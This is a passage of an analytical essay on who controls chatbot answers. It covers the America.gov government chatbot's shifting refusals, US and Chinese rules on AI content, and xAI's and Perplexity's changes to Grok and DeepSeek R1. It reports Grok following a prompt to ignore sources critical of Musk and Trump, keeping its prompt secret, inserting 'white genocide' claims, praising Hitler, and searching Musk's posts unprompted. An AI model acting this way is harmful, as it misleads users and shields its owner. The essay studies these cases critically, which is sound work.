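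Facebook had to reverse a rule of this kind within four months. In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, it began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Facebook had treated an open question as settled, though its reversal did not mean the claim was true. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. YouTube had ended its separate COVID-19 rules by December 2024, and in September 2025 its parent company said it would let creators banned under them apply to return.

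The companies had a reasonable motive for deferring to the WHO. False cures were spreading during an emergency, and their staff could not judge thousands of medical claims a day. Deferring also protected them from accusations that they had invented their own standard of truth. But it led them to copy the agency's mistakes across their services when criticism could have helped correct them.

The precedent is more worrying for chatbots than for platforms. When YouTube removes a video, the person who posted it knows and can complain or post it elsewhere. But if a developer makes a model follow a health agency's position, nobody is told that the model would otherwise have answered differently.

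### How an outsider can recognise experts

A developer deciding which side to believe, like a parent, is usually not an epidemiologist. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two rival experts without the knowledge to judge their arguments directly. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's credentials, what interests or biases each may have, and how often each has been right before.

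Goldman's most useful point concerns numbers. Let $H$ be a claim, $X$ one expert's endorsement of it and $Y$ a second expert's. Then the odds that the claim is true, after hearing both, are

$$\frac{P(H\mid X,Y)}{P(\neg H\mid X,Y)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim starts with even odds of being true. One endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Endorsement by a second expert who judges independently raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one decides, the second endorsement will follow the first whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 80%, even after a hundred such endorsements.

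This is why 40 studies by separate teams in seven countries should count for far more than 40 government web pages that follow one secretary's instruction. The difference matters particularly for language models, because a statement that many websites copy from a single source appears many times in the training text. It also matters for chatbots that retrieve sources, including the government's chatbot on America.gov, which cites these agencies.

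The main objection to Goldman is that a novice needs expertise to use most of the evidence he proposes. To check whether an epidemiologist has been right before, the novice has to know the answers to earlier epidemiological questions. Goldman replied that some predictions become easy to check later, such as whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named. This kind of check works poorly for vaccines and autism, because measuring the outcome takes a large study.

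Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that someone with a basic education and access to the web can judge scientists well enough without understanding the science. They can rank expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers in the relevant field and its recognised leaders. They can then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest and selective quotation, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a claim without answering its critics. Finally, they can check whether researchers in the field agree. Her main example was climate change, for which surveys and reviews had already documented a consensus.

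Her criteria work well on the autism page. Kennedy is a lawyer, the CDC's career scientists had no part in the change, and the selective use of the Danish study is the kind of sign she tells people to look for. Neil Levy raises the main difficulty in *Bad Beliefs* (2021), which is that people who want to mislead the public can imitate the signs of expertise by founding journals and institutes and collecting degrees. The CDC's revision goes beyond imitation because it appeared on the website of a real scientific agency, so a reader who judged the page by its institution would have trusted it.

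Peter Vickers proposed a stricter test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) to identify claims that scientists will never overturn. On his view, a claim qualifies if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and if those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. He argued that no claim that met this standard has later turned out to be false. Many geologists rejected continental drift for decades, but the rejection was never close enough to unanimous worldwide to be a counterexample.

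The 95% is hard to measure, but Vickers and a network of colleagues have tried. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, asking whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They quickly received 6,807 replies, which shows that such surveys are practical. But two-thirds of the scientists did not answer, and most who did were not virologists.

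The choice of which scientists count as relevant can change the result. Suppose a survey in mid-2020 had found that 95% of 1,000 aerosol scientists thought COVID-19 was airborne, but only 20% of 4,000 infection-control specialists did. The aerosol scientists alone would have reached the threshold, while the two groups together would have reached only 35%. Anyone applying the test would first have had to decide whether the question belonged to physics or to medicine, which was a large part of the dispute.

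### Three rules for a model

A developer could have a model defer to the official body, follow researchers' consensus, or weigh the evidence itself. The table shows the answer each rule would probably have produced in the two cases.

| Question | Official body | Consensus | Own weighing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is COVID-19 airborne? (April 2020) | No | The relevant fields disagree | Unclear, but the case for "no" is weak |
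| Do vaccines cause autism? (December 2025) | CDC: not ruled out. WHO: no link | No link | No link, with less direct evidence for some infant vaccines |

Deferring to the official body takes little effort and is predictable, and anyone can check whether the model repeats the agency correctly. It also gives good answers most of the time, as it still does for the timing of measles shots. But, as with hormone therapy, the rule fails when official bodies disagree, as the CDC and the WHO do here. If the rule specifies one body in advance, whoever controls that body can change the model's answers without persuading any scientists. Under a rule that specified the CDC, Kennedy would have changed every such model's answers about autism by having one web page rewritten.

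Following the scientific consensus gives the right answer about vaccines, and nobody can change that consensus by appointing a new official. The rule works less well in the early months of a new problem. In April 2020, a developer looking for the consensus would probably have asked infection-control specialists, who mostly agreed with the WHO. The rule would have helped only if the developer had also asked people who study how particles move through air, and if the model could answer that there was no consensus yet.

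In the COVID-19 case, a model that weighed the evidence itself might have done best. It could have detected that the WHO's brief treated a lack of reports as proof of absence, and aerosol physics was already in the published literature. But the CDC's page shows the risk of letting a model weigh the evidence. The page cites real studies, reviews and a figure from a supplement, but the selection is biased, so a model that retrieved it could reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. Even a model given the right evidence can get the answer wrong, as Zeng and colleagues found with revised guidelines. And while anyone can look up the CDC's reasons and dispute them, a model's private judgement would reach millions of people without anyone being accountable for it.

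The scientific consensus is a better default than an agency's position or the model's own reading of the evidence, provided the model can say when no consensus exists. An agency should have the final word only on facts about itself, such as what it currently recommends. The model can use its own reading to catch errors, for example by noticing that a confident statement has very little evidence behind it. It can also use that reading to tell users about a real dispute without presenting unequal sides as equal.

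This check is most useful to a developer when an agency changes its position. Before overwriting the model's answer, the developer can find out what new evidence the agency cites, whether its own scientists took part, and whether comparable bodies in other countries agree. The CDC's revision fails on all three. The WHO's changes in 2020 and 2021 do much better because they followed published research and outside criticism. The check would not have caught the WHO's original mistake, because health agencies in several countries were giving similar advice in March 2020. But a developer could have compared the WHO's post with the brief published a day later and seen that the evidence did not justify the word "FACT".

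## America.gov and government rules on what chatbots say

Unlike a private developer, a chatbot that answers only from government pages can't stop deferring to an agency whose reasons are bad. President Trump launched such a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that the site promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Within hours, its answers had contradicted Trump on several subjects, and it had begun refusing to answer some questions it had just answered.

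America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites, according to Stan (2026) in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. It uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, runs it. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) had placed the studio inside the White House Office, so its staff answer to the president more directly than most agency staff do.

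### Two days of answers

Reporters quickly asked the chatbot about subjects on which Trump disputes the record. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). It attributed recent warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump prefers to call the Department of War.

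Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, compared the chatbot's answers with the president's recent speeches. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden. The chatbot's answer was 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of the bankruptcy code for family farmers and fishermen. That figure covers one year and one kind of filing, so it isn't an exact test of the claim, but it is far below tens of thousands.

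The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The table puts the main reports in order.

| Date and time in Washington | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Did fraud change the 2020 result? | Official sources do not show that it did |
| 29 September, later in the launch event | The 2020 election again, and Trump's impeachments and convictions | Refused as "political questions" |
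| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down sharply? | No, with official price data |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same question | Refused |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered |
| 30 September, 9:15 am | Who won in 2020? | Refused for one reporter, though a colleague in Arkansas was told Biden |
| 30 September | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refused |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, with official price data |
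| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden |

The clearest reversal is on election fraud, because the news agency AFP asked about it on both days for its report, published in The Straits Times as *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). On the first day, the chatbot replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. On the second, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But its answer on inflation remained, although it contradicted the president just as plainly.

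The winner of a presidential election is a matter of record, and the government publishes the electoral vote. A chatbot that refuses to name the winner hasn't said anything false, and a website for passports and Medicare has a legitimate reason to stay out of party politics. But someone who gets a refusal could conclude that the result is a matter of opinion.

### Did anyone change the settings?

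Nobody outside the government knows whether the White House made the America.gov chatbot stop answering. Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, appeared in Fortune under a headline stating that it had, but the article gives no evidence of who was responsible. Legum wrote that the administration had made the site less useful, which is an inference from the chatbot's refusals. AFP was more careful and said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted anything. The White House neither confirmed nor denied making changes, and promised only that the site would "continue to be updated".

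Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked specialists for other explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, pointed out that a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a question near its limit for political content might get an answer one time and a refusal the next. That limit might also differ between Gemini and Grok. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may receive a reply written earlier for someone else. Rumman Chowdhury, director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but added that the site's guardrails could be steering its answers toward what the president or his party wants.

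The first day's timing makes a deliberate change plausible. If the chatbot's settings never changed and it refused such questions one time in five, the chance of it refusing the Associated Press's three subjects in a row would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. But this assumes the refusals were independent, and a model that treats one question as political will probably treat similar ones the same way. Stored replies would make runs of refusals even longer. Reporters across the country were also testing the site, and a refusal was more newsworthy than a repeated answer.

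The chatbot was naming Biden again by late afternoon on the second day, which is evidence against a permanent ban on embarrassing answers. Somebody may have added an instruction and then loosened it, or the instruction may have been there from the start and applied to only some questions. The wording of the refusals suggests that some instruction existed. Lotz and AFP separately received replies declining "political commentary", and the chatbot used the same phrase when Lotz asked about its guardrails. That doesn't show who wrote the instruction or when.

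The GSA could settle this by publishing the chatbot's instructions and the times they were in force, as Anthropic does, at least in part, for its consumer apps. The agency did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

Officials can also change the chatbot's answers without touching its settings, by rewriting the pages it draws on. Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. These include the CDC, which has revised its page on autism. America.gov could contradict Trump in September because thousands of pages still held figures and findings that earlier or relatively independent officials had published.

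### Truthfulness as a condition of sale

Trump's earlier executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

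The order responds to a real failure. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Vikings and America's founders with the wrong race or sex, apparently because Google had tuned it to show a variety of people. Google apologised. The truth-seeking principle is hard to fault as a description of how a model should answer, but it is difficult to decide whether a given answer meets it.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must obtain a supplier's usage policy, a summary of how the company built and tested the model, and guidance for users, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases, an agency can ask for more, such as the system prompt and the results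 of bias tests. The guidance sensibly avoids an official list of correct answers, but this leaves each agency to judge whether a disputed answer was untruthful. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking the principles can also have to pay for shutting the model down, which gives it a reason to avoid answers that the agency's leaders might dislike.

The order isn't neutral about every factual question either. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideological concepts to be kept out of models. Political movements use both terms, but researchers can test whether employers treat identical applications differently depending on the name at the top, and many have. A developer that wanted to keep its federal contracts might train a model to avoid the subject. The order's requirement for truthful answers would not clearly forbid this, because the model would have stated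 nothing false.

Legally, the order covers only what the government buys. In practice it may also affect what other customers get, because the federal government is one of the largest customers and developers have little reason to train a separate model for each one. The order's two principles don't clearly bind an agency that writes its own instructions for a model after buying it. On America.gov, Google and SpaceX could meet every condition while the GSA's system prompt told the model not to discuss elections.

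### Which laws make a model lie?

In December 2025 Trump applied the argument to state laws with another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that require models to alter their truthful outputs. He also told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement within 90 days explaining when federal law overrides such laws. The reasoning is that a company deceives its customers if it changes a true answer into a false one, even when a state requires the change.

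The order's example was Colorado, whose 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The order said this might force models to produce false results. That description may not fit, because a law can change a lender's decisions without changing its model's estimates. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the bank rejects everyone above 8%. Making the model report 6% would require a false output, but raising the bank's limit to 12% would change who gets a loan without altering the estimate. Much of what anti-discrimination law requires of lenders is a change to how they decide, like the higher limit, though a company might be tempted to comply by distorting the estimate.

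A policy statement would give the FTC's view of the law, but courts would still have to decide whether a particular state law survives. In 2026 the commission is publicly known to have pursued a different use of its power over deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). These documents concern how companies behave and what they promise, which a consumer agency is much better placed to judge than whether a model's claims about the world are true.

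### China's rules for public chatbots

China's government claims far more control over what chatbots say. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the general public in mainland China, regardless of who buys them. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not call for the overthrow of the socialist system, damage the country's image or undermine national unity. The same article prohibits false and harmful information.

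A draft of the measures from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable. Providers still have a duty to overwrite. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

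*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from early 2024, describes how a company can prove that it complies. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those in a test. A company therefore can't pass by having its model refuse every political question. The model needs acceptable answers on those subjects, and the state ultimately decides what is acceptable.

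Much of this is ordinary consumer protection, such as rules against invented medical advice, which benefit Chinese users as much as anyone. But the same system also covers answers about events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989, when the army killed civilians on the orders of the party that still governs China. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to answer questions about it or repeat the official position, though an American company later retrained one Chinese model to answer them. Chinese citizens have no independent courts or free press to contest the official version through, so a mistake or a lie in it can last for decades.

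### When the government is the customer

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was the one worried about someone else controlling a model. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence work.

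On 25 September 2026, four days before America.gov launched, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

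The technical worry is reasonable, whatever the Pentagon's motives. A military planner who relies on a model needs to know that its answers won't change because the supplier has changed its mind about a war. But the same worry applies to any supplier that keeps control of a model after selling access to it, whether or not it has asked for limits on the model's use. It also applies to America.gov, whose users depend on settings that the GSA controls and that they can't see, and have no contract with the agency to renegotiate.

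### What a government is entitled to decide

The case for official answers is strongest in elections, because a citizen who misses a registration deadline after a chatbot gives last year's date loses a vote that a later correction can't restore. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults say they use AI chatbots, and that commercial ones were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates in the weeks before the November 2026 midterms. A nonprofit group commissioned an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to common voter questions in 63 contested races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that accuracy differed substantially between services and that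 there were significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish.

The law and the election office set the deadline, so a model's answer that differs from the office's current notice is almost certainly wrong. The same is true of passport fees and the documents required for a Medicare application. Models should defer to the official body on these questions, and a company that lets its model guess from old web pages does people a disservice.

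Supporters of state authority can add that a government is easier to hold to account than a company. Voters can remove it, legislators can question its officials, and journalists can demand its documents under freedom of information laws. Google's users, unlike its shareholders, can't remove its management. A common public record is also useful in itself. If every chatbot took official figures from the same pages, people who disagreed about economic policy could at least start from the same inflation rate, and anyone who doubted it could look up how the government calculated it.

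These are good arguments, and America.gov met few of their conditions in its first two days. It linked its answers to official pages, but two people who asked who won in 2020 could get different replies on the same day, so it didn't provide a common record. Voters also can't hold anyone accountable for changing the settings if they can't find out whether the settings changed. The federal government isn't the right authority for most voting questions, because states and counties run American elections. A federal chatbot should send voters looking for their polling place to the county's own notice.

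The more serious objection is that the state has a stake in many of the disputed facts. Trump was a candidate in 2020 and still maintains that he won. Every president has an interest in the inflation rate, every health secretary in the safety record of a programme he has started or cut, and every army in the number of civilians it has killed. No private company has all of these interests at once, though companies have plenty of their own. Governments can reduce the conflict by making the people who compile statistics independent of the officials the figures might embarrass, but that independence isn't guaranteed. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and alleged, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. A year later, America.gov used the bureau's price data to contradict him.

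Official figures are still useful to a chatbot. The bureau's price index is the best single source on American consumer prices, and a model that ignored it because a president had attacked the bureau would give worse answers. How much a model defers to the government should depend on whether the government settles a question by deciding it, as it does with a filing deadline, or only collects evidence about it, as it does with prices and the effects of vaccines. In the second case, the model should judge the figures by their methods and their agreement with other evidence, and an official who dislikes them should have to publish better ones.

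An election result depends on both official decisions and evidence. Biden won in 2020 because the states certified their votes and Congress counted the electoral votes, 306 to 232, after courts and recounts had given the losing side many chances to prove otherwise. Once that process is finished, neither the losing candidate nor a later president has the right to withdraw the result.

The GSA will soon face harder cases than these. Trump's launch-day order gave the budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their online services, and from 2027 people should be able to apply for benefits through the site. If someone loses Medicare coverage after following a wrong answer about a deadline, the case may depend on what the chatbot told them at the time. The public's evidence of what the chatbot said on the afternoon of 29 September 2026 is mainly reporters' screenshots.

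## Grok and R1 1776: companies changing a model's answers

When America.gov's answers changed within a day, the public could only guess whether anyone had altered its settings. xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has often confirmed such changes, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has sometimes announced them in advance. xAI is now part of SpaceX. Grok runs as a separate app and as an account on Musk's social network X, where it answers users in public. In 2025 xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's system prompt, which affected its answers about politics, history and Musk. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Both companies said they were making a model more truthful, and each decided for itself which facts the model should give.

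### Two changes that xAI disowned

Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, users of X found that Grok had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could still search the web, but it had to disregard pages because of what they concluded, so anyone who asked who spreads misinformation would get an answer based only on sources that didn't accuse either man. Musk was then working for Trump in the White House.

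Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed the instruction on an employee who had added it to Grok's prompt without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI withdrew the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said xAI leaves its prompts unprotected so that people can read them. But the prompt included an instruction not to reveal it, which Babuschkin called a safeguard against accidental disclosure, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

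On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other things. The phrase refers to the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised extermination. Musk, who grew up there, has repeated versions of it. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

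xAI identified neither the person nor the wording, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes. Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same change. If that is right, an instruction about South Africa altered an answer about the Holocaust, so a sentence in a prompt can spill over onto other facts much as an edit to the weights can.

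Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. The company also promised to stop employees from changing a prompt without review and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, said in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publishing the prompts could be useful, but warned that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

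### The changes Musk asked for

That summer Musk asked for changes himself. In June, one of Grok's replies to a user was that right-wing political violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, but gave no figures. On another occasion, Grok's answer for the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his, according to WUSF (2025). A company that thought Grok was wrong about political violence could have pointed to a better count of deaths, but the question about the greatest threat has no factual answer to correct.

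On 21 June Musk announced that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then train on the result. He also invited users of X to submit facts that were politically incorrect but true.

The complaint behind the plan has some merit, since developers do train models on retracted papers and other uncorrected text. But under Musk's plan, the old model's output would determine what counted as an error, and the new model would be trained on text that no longer contradicted it. Implanted falsehoods are easiest to detect when they contradict the other things a model has learned, and rewriting the whole corpus would remove those contradictions. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI went ahead. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the company shares no information about its training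 data and scored 14 out of 100 on a transparency index.

xAI has published one rewritten body of knowledge, and it already reaches people who never use Grok. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Grok writes, and other companies' chatbots cite it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, give an estimate from March 2026 of about 356,000 citations in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, against roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. They found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August. The entry on SpaceX still lacked the company's June stock market listing, although several readers had submitted it. A ChatGPT user could therefore receive an outdated fact that xAI had written and OpenAI had never examined.

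### The July prompts

By 6 July xAI had added two lines to Grok's published prompt. One told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Both can be defended in the abstract, since journalists make mistakes and true claims can be unpopular. But they applied to every subject, so nobody at xAI could have reviewed all the answers they would affect. An editor who changes one medical fact at least knows which answer should change.

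On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised, took Grok offline for a time and removed instructions from its prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. In its investigation, xAI took out lines of the prompt to see which were responsible and blamed three, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as not afraid "to offend people who are politically correct", one had it match the tone of the post it was answering, and one had it reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company's statement, copied in *Groks instructies*, attributes them to old code that was active for 16 hours.

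The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a few lines in the prompt could not fully explain this behaviour, because a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into it. If so, xAI had also done less than its rivals to train Grok against it.

The withdrawal was short. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored a version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

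### What The New York Times measured

*The New York Times* tested the effect of these changes in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. Its reporters used the interface that xAI sells to programmers to ask Grok 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They in effect recreated older versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

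By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the answers shifted sharply left when xAI withdrew its instructions after the Hitler posts, and that this shift reversed within days.

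The totals alone are weak evidence. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If 35 answers moved and each was equally likely to move left or right, 21 or more would move right about 16% of the time. The reversals are more convincing, and so are individual answers. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt, but under the July prompt it answered that data suggest the left is associated with more violent incidents. Incidents and deaths are different measures, so the July answer doesn't strictly contradict the statement Musk had complained about, but it would give a reader the opposite impression.

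xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests the instructions caused the difference. But they did not give xAI full control over Grok's answers. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a company that sells testing tools, put Grok to the right of most rivals but still left of centre, and found it harsher on Musk's own companies than any other model tested.

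### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish Grok's prompts, and in this it went further than most. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their deployed models. Published prompts make a test like the *Times*'s possible, and a company that kept them secret would have been much harder to catch.

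The prompts xAI published on GitHub were incomplete almost from the start. Willison found that they had never included the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed for Grok's conduct on 8 July. He concluded that xAI was copying the prompts over by hand and urged it to automate the process. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, xAI had last updated the collection in December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* also listed the last change as six months old. Either xAI had left Grok's prompts unchanged for half a year, which would be unusual for the company, or it had stopped publishing the changes.

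The promised review step is harder for outsiders to check. xAI said in July 2025 that it tests changes to Grok before release, yet the faulty lines stayed in use for 16 hours. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the risk management framework xAI issued a month later describes no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

Even a complete set of prompts would not have explained all of Grok's behavior. When xAI released Grok 4 that July, users reading its searches saw that it looked for Musk's posts on X before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The prompt contained no instruction to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. Reporters at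 AFP found that it did so only for certain questions, according to SpaceDaily. The company then added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An owner's opinions can therefore reach the public through a model without anyone deciding that they should.

### R1 1776

DeepSeek's R1 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in January 2025, but it gave evasive answers on subjects that Chinese rules restrict. Perplexity wanted to use R1 for American customers. The model's evasive answers about Taiwan, for instance, made it less useful for financial analysis, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. On 18 February 2025, a few days before the row over Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after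 the year of American independence.

Perplexity had human experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. It used the list to build a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in many languages, and ran it over questions from users who had given permission. This produced 40,000 questions, which the company paired with new answers and the reasoning behind them. It then fine-tuned the model on these pairs, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*.

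Perplexity said that finding good answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, but it has not disclosed where they came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. That is a serious omission, because those answers determined what the model would now present as fact. A company could draw on decades of journalism and testimony about the killings around Tiananmen Square, but Taiwan's status is a political dispute as well as a factual question, and an answer that Beijing would censor isn't necessarily neutral.

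Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples to test the new model. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*. The company also reported that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before. But the main test measured willingness to answer, so a model that answered every question with a confident falsehood could have passed.

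*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 2025 study by Rager, Wendler and colleagues, searched systematically for subjects that models refuse to discuss. A smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, showed little censorship. But a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up less memory so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, again refused questions in line with the Chinese government's positions. The retraining had evidently suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. Many people who download open models run compressed copies, so some could end up with a censored model without knowing it.

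### What distinguishes them, apart from the outcome

A comparison of the two companies' changes has to rest on things that someone who disagreed with both companies could check. Most readers outside China will think that Perplexity improved its model and that xAI often made Grok worse, but a rule that allows only good changes doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know which changes are good. Musk, like Perplexity, believed he was removing a bias.

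| | Grok in 2025 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company disclosed | Prompts, with gaps | Steps and quantities, but not the source of the answers |
| Who chose the content | Musk and xAI's staff | Unnamed experts for the topics, Perplexity for the answers |
| How outsiders can compare versions | Rerun the published prompts | Download both models |
| How to object | Complain on X | Post on the model's public page |

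Perplexity does better on most of these, though not by as much as its reputation suggests. Its use of experts matters little because nobody knows who they were or whether they checked the answers as well as the topics. The open weights matter much more. Anyone can put the same question to DeepSeek's original and to R1 1776, and Rager and colleagues could find the fault in the compressed copy without asking permission. Perplexity also added a choice, since DeepSeek's version remained available, while xAI changed the answers of a product people were already using.

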